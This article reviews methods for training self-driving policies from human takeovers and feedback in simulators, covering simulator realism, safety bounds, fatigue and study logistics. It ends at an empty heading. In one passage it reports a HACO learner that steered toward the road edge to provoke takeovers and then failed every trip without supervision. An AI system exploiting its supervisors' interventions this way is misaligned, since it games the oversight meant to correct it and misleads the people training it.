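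This result suggests that people don't take more risks just because nothing can happen to them. It may not apply to worse hazards, since a gym ball does little harm even to a real car. Most of the people in the simulator had also already encountered the ball on the track. Gemonet and colleagues tried to limit the influence of that encounter by presenting the sessions as unrelated studies, and recruited 13 people who drove only in the simulator as a check.

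### What better equipment adds

The cheapest set-up is a desktop screen with a gamepad, a keyboard or a mouse. In *ParkingWorld*, the operator watched the car from above, adjusted its speed and steering with a mouse and changed direction with the keyboard. The software then calculated the steering angle and speed that would have produced the car's movement, so that the corrections had the same form as the learner's own actions. This conversion can't add fine adjustments the operator didn't make. Yu and colleagues expect a wheel and pedals to improve the results, but they did not try them.

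*PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) used a much fuller set-up. Its 15 participants sat in a racing seat with a wheel and pedals, facing three 50-inch screens that covered about 130 degrees of view. A wheel allows small, continuous corrections, and a wide view lets drivers check for crossing traffic before they pull out. Each participant drove each of their CARLA routes three times, under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and average speeds were 9.8, 13.2 and 17.5 mph respectively. The aggressive instructions included tailgating and cutting off merging vehicles, which researchers could hardly ask people to do on a public road.

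The set-up also gave participants help that real drivers don't have. An overhead view showed the surrounding vehicles, and a red flag on the screen warned of hazards. The learner received only the front camera's image and the car's speed and route. If a participant waited for a car that was visible only from above, the recording shows the wait without the car that caused it.

The learner drove in a given style by looking up participants' recordings of similar situations and using them as examples. Its average speed was 20 per cent higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, while the participants' own speed had been 79 per cent higher, on different routes. Its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, was between 88 and 90 in all three styles. The score was 89 when the examples were recordings of a rule-based driver. The choice of human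 examples therefore affected the learner's style much more than its competence.

A moving platform adds some of the forces of braking and cornering, which a fixed seat can't convey. The one that Gemonet and colleagues used tilts the cabin and slides it around an area of 10 by 5.5 metres. Physical cues like these should matter most when a car is close to losing its grip, as in racing. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, trained a racing learner on data that professional drivers had recorded in a simulator. They wanted lap times that engineers could use to choose a car's settings, so a trick that worked only in the simulator would have been useless. The learner therefore had to maximise its progress while keeping a measure of similarity to the professionals above a limit:

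$$r^s=\exp(-\alpha\,d^2),\qquad \mathbb{E}[r^s]\ge\hat{R}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from a reference line based on the professionals' laps, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. This is the constrained problem of safe reinforcement learning, except that the constraint is on similarity to human driving instead of safety. The constrained learner lapped the main track in 66.2 seconds and averaged 0.29 metres from the reference line. A learner trained without the similarity reward took 67.2 seconds and averaged 0.77 metres from the line. The constrained learner also corrected some flaws in the human driving, such as lifting off the throttle too early before braking.

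Neither Srewa and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues repeated their training with data from simpler equipment, so their results don't show how much the equipment contributed. The closest evidence is from the original tests of PVP in MetaDrive, where the learner did best with a gamepad and worst with a wheel. Only one run used a wheel, so this doesn't show that wheels are worse, but it gives researchers little reason to expect a large gain from buying one.

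### Traffic with nobody in it

Srewa and colleagues argue that simulated traffic behaves too uniformly. Real roads have both timid and pushy drivers, and the difference matters most at merges and at turns across oncoming traffic. But their own participants drove among cars controlled by CARLA's software. Someone who has learned that simulated cars always leave the same gap can safely take over later than they could among human drivers, and an agent trained on those takeovers would learn the same timing.

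One solution is to put a second person in the scene. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 pairs of participants who wore headsets and drove with wheels and pedals in a shared simulation called StrangeLand. Each pair met at an intersection without signs, and timed traffic lights on the approach made them more likely to arrive together. The paper analyses the situation in which the drivers came from opposite directions and both had to turn left, with no clear right of way.

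DiPirro and colleagues modelled each driver's acceleration and turning as a response to the other car's position and to the distance between the car that crossed first and its ideal path. With software traffic, only one driver in such an encounter is human. Both are human in StrangeLand, so a driver can edge forward, see the other person hesitate, and go. A takeover recorded there would include this negotiation, but they did not train a learner, and each session needs two people.

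*CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) offers a cheaper compromise, in which people use a keyboard or a wheel to drive among automated cars in a simulator with simple graphics. The automated cars plan around the human driver but predict that the driver will keep the same speed and steering angle. They can therefore respond to what the driver has just done, but they can't anticipate that the driver will respond to them.

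Bi and Wang also took care to keep simulated time in step with real time, because heavy calculations can slow a simulation. In a takeover study, a slow simulation gives participants extra time to react, even if it looks realistic.

### Why rescues teach caution

Takeovers wouldn't be a fair sample of human driving even in a perfect simulator. Many begin after the learner has made a mistake, when the participant must first get out of danger, usually by slowing down. Li and colleagues attribute the overly cautious driving of HACO's learner to this.

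To illustrate how the bias could arise, suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner brakes in 5 per cent of its own steps and the participant brakes in 40 per cent of takeover steps. If half of each training batch comes from takeovers, as in intervention-weighted regression, then 22.5 per cent of the examples show braking. Because the learner generalises from the states it has seen, it will also brake in some harmless situations that resemble dangerous ones, unless it can recognise danger perfectly.

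Some of what looks like excessive caution in HACO's learner may instead be normal human driving. The learner earned an average reward of 349 per trip, against 387 for soft actor-critic with crashes deducted from its reward, although the two had almost the same success rate. The reward includes a bonus for speed, so the gap is consistent with slow driving. But the people who recorded ordinary drives for the same study earned only 358, despite completing 98 per cent of their trips, and Li and colleagues call their learner conservative in comparison with reinforcement learners, not with people. Comparing its speed on clear roads with the participants' own would help show whether it is more cautious than they are.

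A simulator could strengthen the bias in two ways. If participants brake more readily than on a road, as they did for the gym ball, the learner's training data contains more braking. If they instead let the learner get closer to danger because nothing is at stake, they take over later and have to brake harder. One remedy is to ask participants to take over both when the learner is in danger and when it misses an opportunity, such as a safe chance to overtake a slow vehicle.

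### Feedback that left the simulator

The most direct test of simulator feedback is to train a policy on it and then run the policy in a real vehicle. Two studies that combine simulators with real machines did not run this test.

Peng and colleagues trained their mobile robots with PVP4Real, the version of PVP that also clones corrections. They trained the robots in the real world, in a corridor and an empty car park, because noisy camera images and people's movements are hard to simulate. The operator corrected the robots with a joystick, and the robots learned each task within 15 minutes.

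In the corridor, the delivery robot stopped in all 20 trials for a person who suddenly appeared, while a policy cloned from a similar amount of human driving stopped in 60 per cent. In the car park, a four-legged robot followed a walking person at about four metres in every trial, including through sharp turns that nobody had made during training, where the cloned policy always failed. These are good results for human feedback in general, but they are not evidence about feedback given in a simulator, because the study's simulator experiments used a software expert and the robots learned from scratch.

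*From Learning to Mastery* trained its method, H-DSAC, with human supervision both in a simulator and on a real vehicle. Participants using a steering wheel first supervised 50,000 steps in the MetaDrive simulator and drove for about 14,800 of them. For the real vehicle, however, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch, with a driver who could take over using a switch, the steering wheel or the pedals. After nearly three hours of training, the vehicle gave way to a pedestrian on its training route, and on a second route it drove around an obstacle and through a busy intersection.

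The researchers converted the vehicle's laser scans into 240 distance readings, the same format as in MetaDrive. After adapting the route information somewhat, they could have started from the policy trained in the simulator and counted how many takeovers this saved. That would have measured how much the simulated feedback helped on a real road.

Yu and colleagues did make this kind of transfer. They collected all their corrections in the simulator, and then tested the policy on a real car along with five alternatives:

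| Parking method | Success in the simulator (200 trials) | Success on the real car (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers and repaired failures (*ParkingWorld*) | 88.0% | 80% |
| Ordinary takeovers | 72.0% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning without human corrections | 68.5% | 55% |
| Search-based planner | 55.5% | 35% |
| Imitation learning | 34.0% | 30% |
| Planner using geometric curves | 31.0% | 15% |

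All six methods parked successfully less often on the real car than in the simulator, by 4 to 20.5 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. In human-factors terms, the simulator had relative but not absolute validity for parking success. Using the full set of human corrections raised the success rate over plain reinforcement learning by 19.5 points in the simulator and 25 points on the car. The gain on the car is a difference of only five trials out of 20, so its size is very uncertain.

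Parking is also an easy case for transfer. The car moves slowly, so the operator can correct it without split-second timing. The policy chose only a target speed and steering angle, and a conventional controller converted these into commands for the real car and compensated for its dynamics. Corrections made with a mouse therefore didn't have to work as inputs to real pedals. None of these three studies took a policy that people had taught in a simulator and tested it in real road traffic.

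### How much realism a takeover needs

The parking results support the more general view that feedback from a simulator needs only relative validity. On this view, a takeover doesn't have to look exactly as it would on a road, as long as it comes at the right moment and the participant's action is better than the learner's.

A participant might take over on a real road when a collision is less than three seconds away, but wait until it is less than two seconds away in a simulator, where nothing is at stake. The simulator takeovers would be late, but each would still be a response to real danger, because the same situation would also prompt a takeover on the road. PVP's labels would still be right, since they mainly record that one action was better than another.

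In the same example, the participant in the simulator does nothing when a collision is between two and three seconds away, and PVP treats this as approval. The learner can then settle on a two-second margin that the same person would reject on a road. Relative validity doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the direction of effects, whereas the margin is an absolute quantity.

The strength of a correction is absolute too, but algorithms differ in how much they depend on it. HACO's takeover cost compares only the directions of the agent's and the participant's actions, so it would not change if the participant braked half as hard in the simulator as on a road, whereas behaviour cloning would copy the weak braking. A simulator is less likely to distort preference labels, because a participant only chooses the better of two clips. A safety label requires deciding how close is too close,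 so a simulator can distort it in the same way as a takeover.

The defence also fails if a simulator changes which situations seem dangerous. On a flat screen, for instance, participants might see that the car is near the edge of the road but misjudge how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead. They would then take over mostly near the road's edge and often fail to take over when the gap ahead is short, so the learner would have little chance to learn about following distance.

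Researchers could test whether people take over differently in a simulator by having the same people supervise the same learner there and on a closed track, with soft obstacles in matching positions. If people took over in the same situations but later in the simulator, an algorithm could allow for the delay by treating the last second before each takeover as unsafe. If they took over in different situations, adjusting the timing would not help, and the researchers would have to improve the simulator or collect feedback on those situations on the track.

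## What late, tired or mistaken feedback does to safety

A participant who supervises a learner can fail by missing a dangerous action or reacting to it too late, or by taking over in time and then driving badly. The PVP and HACO papers both calculate how much danger these failures add during training, and later researchers have tried to limit the damage.

### A limit on unwanted actions

The limit that Peng and colleagues derived for PVP counts unwanted actions, meaning actions that go against what the participant intends, whether or not a crash follows. An unwanted action has one of two origins. Either the learner chose it and nobody intervened, or the participant was driving and chose it. The chance of one at any step is therefore

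$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-I)\,C(s,a_n)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[I\,C(s,a_h)\big]\le\kappa+\epsilon\psi$$

Here $C$ is 1 for an unwanted action and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The missed-takeover rate $\kappa$ is the share of all steps on which the learner does something unwanted and the participant lets it pass. The participant's own error rate is $\epsilon$, and $\psi$ is the takeover rate. Adding up the steps of a trip, with the usual discount for later ones, multiplies the result by $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=1/(1-\gamma)$:

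$$S\le\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose a participant misses a takeover on 1 step in 1,000 and makes a mistake on 2 in every 1,000 steps they drive. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a takeover rate of 0.37, as in PVP's keyboard sessions, the limit is $(0.001+0.00074)/0.01=0.17$ unwanted actions. Doubling the missed takeovers raises it to 0.27, while doubling the driving errors raises it only to 0.25, even though $\epsilon$ was the larger rate. Driving errors have less effect because they can occur only on the 37 per cent of steps when the participant drives, whereas missed takeovers count in full. The difference grows as the learner improves and takeovers become rarer. At a takeover rate of 0.1, missed takeovers make up 83 per cent of the limit.

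Discounting makes these numbers look small because the weights of all future steps add up to only 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. Over a 1,000-step trip without discounting, the same rates allow 1.7 unwanted actions. Real rates are probably higher. Peng and colleagues recorded about 77 crashes in 40,000 steps with the keyboard, or 0.0019 per step, and many unwanted actions don't end in a crash.

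The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the stated one, which is that the participant's error rate, averaged over all the states the car visits, is at most $\epsilon$. The proof applies the same rate inside takeovers, but people take over when driving is difficult, so their error rate there could be much higher than average. In the example, someone who would drive perfectly on the easy steps could make mistakes on 0.54 per cent of takeover steps and still average 0.2 per cent overall. The average alone supports only the weaker limit $(\kappa+\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.30 here. The original formula holds if $\epsilon$ is the error rate measured during takeovers.

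$\kappa$ depends on both how often the learner does something unwanted and how often the participant misses it, and both rates can change. If the learner does something unwanted on 2 per cent of steps and the participant misses 5 per cent of those, $\kappa$ is 0.001. If the learner improves to 0.5 per cent but the participant, with less to do, starts missing 20 per cent, $\kappa$ is still 0.001.

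### HACO's bound and the participant's tolerance

Li and colleagues had earlier published a similar bound for HACO. It counts steps that lead to an unsafe state, again with discounting, and has an extra term for how much the participant tolerates:

$$V\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\Big]$$

The tolerance $K'$ measures the largest range of actions that the participant would accept in any state, like $K_\eta$ in the bound for EGPO, HACO's forerunner. If $K'$ is also 1 and the error rates are unchanged, the limit is 0.34.

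The square on $\epsilon$ appears to be a slip. In the line of the proof just before the result, $\epsilon$ isn't squared, and neither is the corresponding term in EGPO's bound. Without the square, the limit in the example is 20, on a scale where 100 means failure at every step. It is so loose because the proof assumes that every action the participant tolerates could leave the car in the state where that participant is most likely to fail later. (The proof also treats the learner's probability density as if it could never exceed 1. A learner that confines its choices to a small range of steering and acceleration has a much higher density than that.)

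HACO's assumptions are stronger than PVP's, however, because they limit the participant's error rate in every state, as PVP's shorter proof requires. Under HACO's assumptions, that proof gives the limit of 0.17 with no tolerance term, as long as $\kappa$ is the probability of a missed takeover. Tolerance still matters, since a more tolerant participant drives less but lets more unwanted actions through.

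### Fatigue, and driving without supervision

Both bounds treat the error rates as constant. If the missed-takeover rate tripled from 0.001 to 0.003 during a session, PVP's limit for a trip would rise from 0.17 to 0.37, even if the participant drove just as well. Both groups knew that attention could be a problem, and Li and colleagues warn that demanding too much of people can exhaust them and lead to incorrect or delayed feedback. Neither group measured how reaction times or missed takeovers changed over a session, so there are no figures to put into the formula.

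Reducing the number of takeovers may not solve this. The participant would have less work but also longer uneventful stretches, and a lapse during one of these is what $\kappa$ measures. Researchers could test this by inserting the same staged mistakes early and late in a session and comparing how many the participant catches.

The bounds also apply only while someone is supervising, and a good supervisor can keep training safe while the learner becomes more dangerous. The HACO learner that headed for the edge of the road to prompt takeovers failed every test trip once it drove without supervision.

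Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, do give a bound on the difference between supervised and unsupervised driving:

$$|J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_n)|\le\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\cdot\|\pi_h-\pi_n\|_1\big]$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_b$ is the mixture of learner and participant that drives in training, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The last factor measures how far the two policies differ during takeovers, from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no actions in common. Suppose takeovers fill 26 per cent of steps and the policies differ by only 0.1 during them. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is $10{,}000\times0.026=260$. The total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Testing the learner without the participant is still the only useful check on how it will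 drive alone.

### How a late takeover penalises the wrong action

Late takeovers also count toward $\kappa$. At ten steps a second, someone who needs half a second to react lets through up to five unwanted actions. If five get through every 500 steps, $\kappa$ is 0.01, ten times the value assumed earlier, and PVP's limit rises to 1.07.

A delay also corrupts the training data. Suppose the learner steers towards a parked car at step 0 and starts to steer away at step 4, and the participant takes over at step 6, also steering away. PVP gives the learner's action at step 6 a value of −1 and the participant's action +1, although the learner was already correcting the mistake. If the two actions are nearly the same, the labels conflict. If the participant steers harder, the labels may train the learner to turn more sharply.

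The original mistake, steering towards the parked car at step 0, gets no label because only the learner was driving. Worse, temporal-difference learning can carry the participant's +1 back to that step. Discounted over six steps, the +1 is still $0.99^6=0.94$, so the mistake may end up with a high value because a good correction followed it. If the participant had taken over at step 0, the same action would have received −1.

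HACO's cosine cost barely penalizes the learner's late correction, but that leaves almost no cost to pass back to the mistake at step 0.

One remedy is to apply the penalty to actions a fixed time before the takeover. Going back six steps would find the mistake in this example, but would miss it if the participant had waited two seconds. Li and colleagues inferred from the way training failed that participants were late, and they report no reaction times that could be used to choose the interval. Peng and colleagues say that PVP does not explicitly allow for delay, unlike COACH, an earlier method that learns from people's ratings.

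In a simulator, researchers can rewind after a failure, as in *ParkingWorld*, so the operator doesn't have to react in time. The operator demonstrates from a state saved before the mistake. Yu and colleagues store a correction only if the car ends up parked, and the operator can retry or discard an unsuccessful one. A clumsy correction that eventually succeeds is still stored. The algorithm also stores the learner's whole failed attempt since the last saved state, without identifying which action caused the failure.

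### A program that decides when to ask

In agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), Xue and colleagues relieve the participant of watching. A second program, the gate, estimates the long-term value of requesting a takeover and of leaving the learner in control, and picks the higher. When it requests one, the participant drives for a fixed number of steps and gives two judgements: whether the request was justified, and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. A reward model learns from the comparisons in the same way as with preference labels. The gate trains on a combination of the two:

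$$r_g=I_{\text{ok}}+\lambda\sum_{k} r_\psi(s_k,a_k)$$

$I_{\text{ok}}$ is 1 if the participant approved the request, $r_\psi$ is the reward model's score for each step of the takeover, and $\lambda$ is 0.03.

The learner receives −1 for its last action before each takeover and 0 for every other action. It doesn't imitate the participant, so bad human driving can't directly become an example to copy. Human driving still affects training, because it determines where the learner resumes. The action just before a takeover may also be harmless, like the late correction in the earlier example. Xue and colleagues rely on reinforcement learning to trace the penalty back to the real mistake over many trips.

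They tested AGSA in the same MetaDrive sessions as PVP and RLIF, with inexperienced students and delayed controls. Each method trained for 20,000 steps with three random seeds:

| Method | Steps requiring the participant | Safety cost in training | Success rate | Safety cost per test trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 0.17 | 6.1 |
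| Ensemble-DAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0.00 | 8.4 |

AGSA had a fifth fewer violations in training than PVP, although participants were involved in only 40 per cent of its steps. This is good evidence that constant watching protects a learner poorly when people are inexperienced and the controls lag. AGSA's finished policy was still unsafe. It had more violations per trip than RLIF's, partly because it drove further. Per 100 points of reward, which mostly reflect distance, AGSA had 2.2 violations, RLIF 2.3 and PVP 3.5.

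Xue and colleagues don't say how many students took part. They report setting the length of takeovers to four steps in every environment, which in driving would be under half a second at the usual ten steps a second. If all 7,900 steps were takeovers of this length, each run would have needed nearly 2,000 takeovers, with two judgements each. Participants could hardly have judged so many with care in a session of at most half an hour.

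The gate shifts the risk of missing a takeover from a person to the gate itself. If it fails to request one, there may be nobody else watching. It also learns less from these failures, because participants judge only the requests it makes. The only signal about a missed request is the reward model's score for the learner's driving, and that model was trained on stretches driven by people.

AGSA guarantees that the combined driving is as safe as the safer of the participant and the learner, up to an error of $\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the learned reward and the true safety cost. At $\gamma=0.99$ this error is 10,000 times $\epsilon_r$. If each step has a safety cost of at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless the reward model is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere.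 The guarantee also assumes that the comparisons reflect safety alone, although participants might prefer a stretch of driving because it was faster or smoother.

AGSA's main premise is that people judge driving more accurately than they drive. That is plausible, since they have time to think when judging, but the experiments don't test it directly. In the supporting robot tests, programs of varying skill controlled the robots, and the simulated judgements came from the task's own reward and a trained value function. Those tests show that AGSA can work despite poor control when the judgements are good. Adding wrong judgements at a known rate would show how quickly its advantage disappears.

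### A traffic model as a second opinion

Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF), Huang and colleagues' method, keeps a person watching but doesn't always carry out their commands. During a takeover, a conventional traffic model also proposes an action. The half of the model that controls speed accelerates the car towards a desired speed and slows it when the gap ahead is too short. With the settings used, the target gap for a car following another at a steady 15 metres per second is $10+1.5\times15=32.5$ metres.

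The other half determines when the car changes lane, by adding the car's own gain in acceleration to a tenth of the total gain or loss for the vehicles behind. If the car would gain 0.5 m/s² and the vehicles behind would lose 1.0 m/s² in total, the result is 0.4 m/s². That exceeds the threshold of 0.2 m/s², so the car changes lane.

A group of neural networks estimates the value of both proposals, and the car follows

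$$a=\begin{cases}a_h & \text{if }\bar{Q}(s,a_h)-\bar{Q}(s,a_{\text{model}})\ge0.5\\ a_{\text{model}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the networks' average estimate. The learner then trains on the chosen action much as it would in HACO. If a tired participant steers towards the edge of the road, for example, the traffic model's action should have the higher value and replace theirs.

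Huang and colleagues compared amateurs, with less than an hour of practice in MetaDrive, and experienced participants, with at least 20 hours:

| Method and participants | Takeover steps | Safety cost in training | Success rate | Safety cost per test trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, amateur | 14,400 | 166 ± 80 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| HACO, experienced | 9,200 | 37 ± 12 | 0.82 | 1.45 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur | 8,800 | 35 ± 23 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
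| PE-RLHF, experienced | 7,900 | 17 ± 10 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

With HACO, amateurs had 4.5 times as many violations in training as experienced participants, but their learners' success rate was only seven points lower. A study that reports only success rates could therefore miss most of the harm from inexperienced supervision. With PE-RLHF, amateurs kept training about as safe as experienced participants did with HACO. The traffic model seems to be responsible for much of this safety. Removing it from PE-RLHF raised the training cost from 17 to 39 and lowered the success rate from 0.85 to 0.73.

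However, the comparison understates the human effort. The networks that choose between the two actions first trained on 10,000 steps of human driving. The 7,900 takeover steps can't include these, so experienced participants drove about 17,900 steps in all, nearly twice as many as with HACO. The networks' training also used the simulator's reward, although the learner received none.

PE-RLHF builds on HAIM-DRL, an earlier method from the same group that learned from takeovers without a reward and also considered the car's effect on traffic flow. HAIM-DRL reached the same success rate of 0.85, with a training cost of 30. Its experiments allowed only one human error, while PE-RLHF's allowed up to five, so PE-RLHF's lower training cost is more impressive than it looks from the figures alone.

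Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish their claim that the learner should do at least as well as the traffic model, however poor the human feedback. The theorem concerns a policy in which the person and the traffic model share all the driving and the better of their actions is always chosen. The learner isn't part of that policy. In training, this choice is made only during takeovers, so if the participant misses a dangerous action, the traffic model doesn't intervene either. After training, the learner drives without either of them.

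The floor is also low. Alone, the traffic model completed 31 per cent of trips and often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles or traffic cones. The theorem is about total reward, whose listed terms are for progress, speed and arrival, while collisions count separately as cost. A learner could therefore earn more reward than the traffic model and still crash more. The amateurs' learners did both, with a safety cost of 0.77 per trip against the traffic model's 0.49. They also travelled further, and their cost per 100 metres was about the same as the traffic model's, at 0.44 against 0.45.

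Huang and colleagues suggest that the amateurs in the study may have become tired or inconsistent. For experienced participants, the networks chose the human action in 60 to 70 per cent of cases throughout training. For amateurs, the share began at a similar level but fell almost to zero by around step 25,000 of 30,000. By then, the amateurs were in effect only deciding when the traffic model should drive.

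The method could also have caused the decline. Kelly and colleagues had warned that people steer badly when their commands take effect only some of the time, because the controls seem to lag. In PE-RLHF, when a participant's action loses the comparison, the car does not follow their steering. They may respond by steering harder, which makes their next action more likely to lose too. Fatigue would be the better explanation if the share recovered after a rest, but the interrupted control would be the cause if the share recovered when the car carried out every command and the networks only recorded which action they would have chosen.

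### Limiting guidance with a risk field

SafeHIL-RL is also meant to protect training from unreliable guidance, but it uses information about the car's surroundings. Yu and colleagues describe it as shared control based on dynamic potential fields and a curriculum for the guidance. A potential field gives each position around the car a risk score, which rises near other vehicles or the edge of the road and changes as traffic moves. The field measures positions along and across the lane, so a bend in the road doesn't distort them. Software can then give less weight to a human command that would take the car somewhere risky. Unlike PE-RLHF, it doesn't have to estimate the command's long-term value.

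Such a field depends on how well risk is defined. It has to locate other vehicles correctly and predict where they will go, and somebody has to decide how quickly the risk rises as a gap closes. That brings back some of the work of writing a cost function. A field that is too cautious could also overrule a participant who is right to pass close to an obstacle. The potential advantage of a field is that software can calculate the risk at every step, whether or not anyone has taken over. If the field could also override the learner, it might prevent some of the dangerous actions that a tired participant misses.

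## What it takes to run a study with participants

Researchers can prevent some of participants' tiredness and inconsistency before training starts by recruiting, briefing and scheduling them carefully. Peng and colleagues published the rules for their PVP sessions in enough detail to follow a participant from recruitment to data recording.

### From recruitment to the first takeover

The participants were five college students aged 20 to 30, all with a driving licence and experience of video games. Someone with a licence should know the traffic rules that the learner has to follow, and someone who plays games will soon get used to a gamepad. The results therefore include no feedback from older drivers, people who have never used a controller, or people who can't drive, who might gain most from a self-driving car.

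A university ethics board approved the study. Participants gave written consent after the researchers had explained the experiments and how they would use the recorded driving. Explaining the use of the recordings matters because they train a policy that may remain in use long after the session. The researchers paid participants and let them pause or stop if they felt any discomfort. They don't state the amount, or whether participants who stopped early received all of it. If pay depends on finishing, people have a reason to continue when they feel unwell.

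Before the experiment, each participant practiced driving without the learner until they had completed at least ten successful trips. Otherwise, their first takeovers would partly reflect their unfamiliarity with the controls. Participants drove the first one or two trips of a training session themselves, then let the learner drive.

The random order of methods and devices spreads any further improvement, or boredom, across the methods. But with only five people, one method could by chance come late for most of them. A Latin square prevents this by using five different orders for the five methods, so that each method comes once in each position.

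To limit fatigue, sessions were to last no more than an hour and be followed by at least three hours' rest. At ten steps a second, the MetaDrive runs of 40,000 steps take 67 minutes, slightly over the limit. The one-hour limit is a sensible precaution, but it is untested because attention wasn't measured.

### Running the simulator and the learner together

When a participant is driving, simulated time has to match real time, so each step of a PVP session in MetaDrive or CARLA has to fit into a tenth of a second. In that time the computer reads the controls, moves the traffic, draws the scene, computes the learner's action and updates the learner on a batch of recorded steps. If each step took 105 milliseconds instead of 100, every car would appear to drive about 5 per cent too slowly. Peng and colleagues' computer, which had one consumer graphics card, was faster than necessary, so they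 capped its speed.

Bi and Wang measured how far a simulation can drift from real time. After $N$ steps the accumulated error is

$$E_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\Delta t_n-\Delta t)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the intended length of a step and $\Delta t_n$ its actual length. In a test with steps of 10 milliseconds, the error reached 2.0 seconds without any correction and 0.09 seconds with their method. The method runs the automated car's slow planning calculations separately, so that they don't hold up the display. If the simulation still falls behind, it skips frames and runs faster than real time until it has caught up.

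The correction keeps the simulation clock right on average, but a participant who is about to take over may see the traffic jump. The simulation still slowed briefly to a tenth of its normal speed. Researchers studying reaction times should therefore log both real and simulated time and mark any takeover that coincides with a stutter.

The car can also jolt when the participant takes over from the learner. In PVP, participants drive for as long as they hold down a button (a second button stops the session in an emergency). Suppose the learner is steering at 0.3 through a bend while the participant's wheel is centred. Taking over would set the steering to 0, and the car would run wide. A motorised wheel that turns with the learner's steering would avoid this. Software could also blend the two commands over a few steps, but the car would then follow neither exactly, so the researchers would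 have to record the blended command as well.

Keyboards also distort the start of a takeover because the steering builds up gradually. In Bi and Wang's simulator, holding down a steering key changes the steering by 0.2 every tenth of a second, up to 0.65, so a driver who wants 0.6 gets it after three tenths of a second. If a takeover study used such a keyboard, PVP would give the weaker commands sent before then a value of +1, as if the participant had chosen them.

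PVP requires the software to store the state, the learner's action and the next state while the learner drives. During a takeover, it must also store the participant's action alongside the learner's, so the learner has to keep choosing actions that the car doesn't carry out. Li and colleagues also recorded at each step whether the participant was driving, because HACO penalises only the first step of a takeover.

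An ordinary driving log doesn't contain the rejected actions, and researchers can't easily reconstruct them later. Training changes the learner after every step, so they would need a saved copy from each moment of the takeover. Storing the actions as they occur takes little storage. A MetaDrive state contains about 260 numbers, so 40,000 states take up about 40 megabytes.

Records also have to be frequent enough to show when a correction starts. Srewa and colleagues saved one every quarter of a second for *PersonaDrive*, which suited recordings of whole drives. In a takeover log, that rate could put the recorded start of a correction off by two steps of a PVP session.

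### What participants thought of the learners

Peng and colleagues asked participants to rate each takeover method from 1 to 5 on three questions. Compliance was how well the learner did what they intended, and performance was how quickly it learned and how well it drove. On the stress question, a higher score means less stress. These are the averages and standard deviations:

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (higher is more relaxed) |
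|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 0.9 |

PVP scored 2.4 points better than HACO on stress, a convincing gap even with only five participants. Its leads over intervention-weighted regression are less certain. Participants also thought HACO performed better than human-gated DAgger but found it more stressful to train, which success rates alone would not show.

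It is unclear how many answers each average represents. Five whole-number answers always average to a multiple of 0.2, but five of the twelve averages, such as 3.7 and 4.5, do not fit this pattern, so some participants must have rated a method more than once or not at all. The wording of the stress question may also have helped PVP, because it gave oscillation and unexpected behaviour as examples of what makes training tiring, and Peng and colleagues had designed PVP to avoid both. They don't mention whether participants knew which method the researchers had designed.

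### Why jittery learners exhaust people

HACO's learner picks each action at random from a range of likely ones, so its steering twitches even on a clear road. As an invented example, suppose a participant gets worried when the steering is more than 0.3 away from a sensible value. If the learner's steering varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.15, the steering crosses the limit on 4.6 per cent of steps, or about once every two seconds. Most of these twitches would disappear at the next step, but the participant can't tell which one is the start of a real swerve.

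Reacting to every twitch tires participants and produces misleading data, since each takeover marks a random action as a mistake even if the learner's usual choice was fine. Warning participants in advance is difficult. Peng and colleagues displayed the learner's next action in a simple grid game that waits for each move, but they judged that driving leaves too little time to read such a display.

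PVP uses a deterministic policy, without random variation in its actions, so a participant who has seen the learner cut a corner once can be ready for it next time. In the CARLA simulator, restoring the random variation nearly doubled the steps that participants had to drive, from 6,600 to 12,300. But a deterministic learner explores less by itself, so the variety has to come from the traffic and the participant's corrections.

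Removing randomness doesn't help every method. In CARLA, a deterministic version of HACO completed 20 per cent of its trips, compared with 40 per cent for the original, although these appear to be single runs. Jitter can also have causes other than randomness. On a straight road, HACO's steering became less stable as training went on. Peng and colleagues did not see this with PVP.

### Motion sickness and the people who drop out

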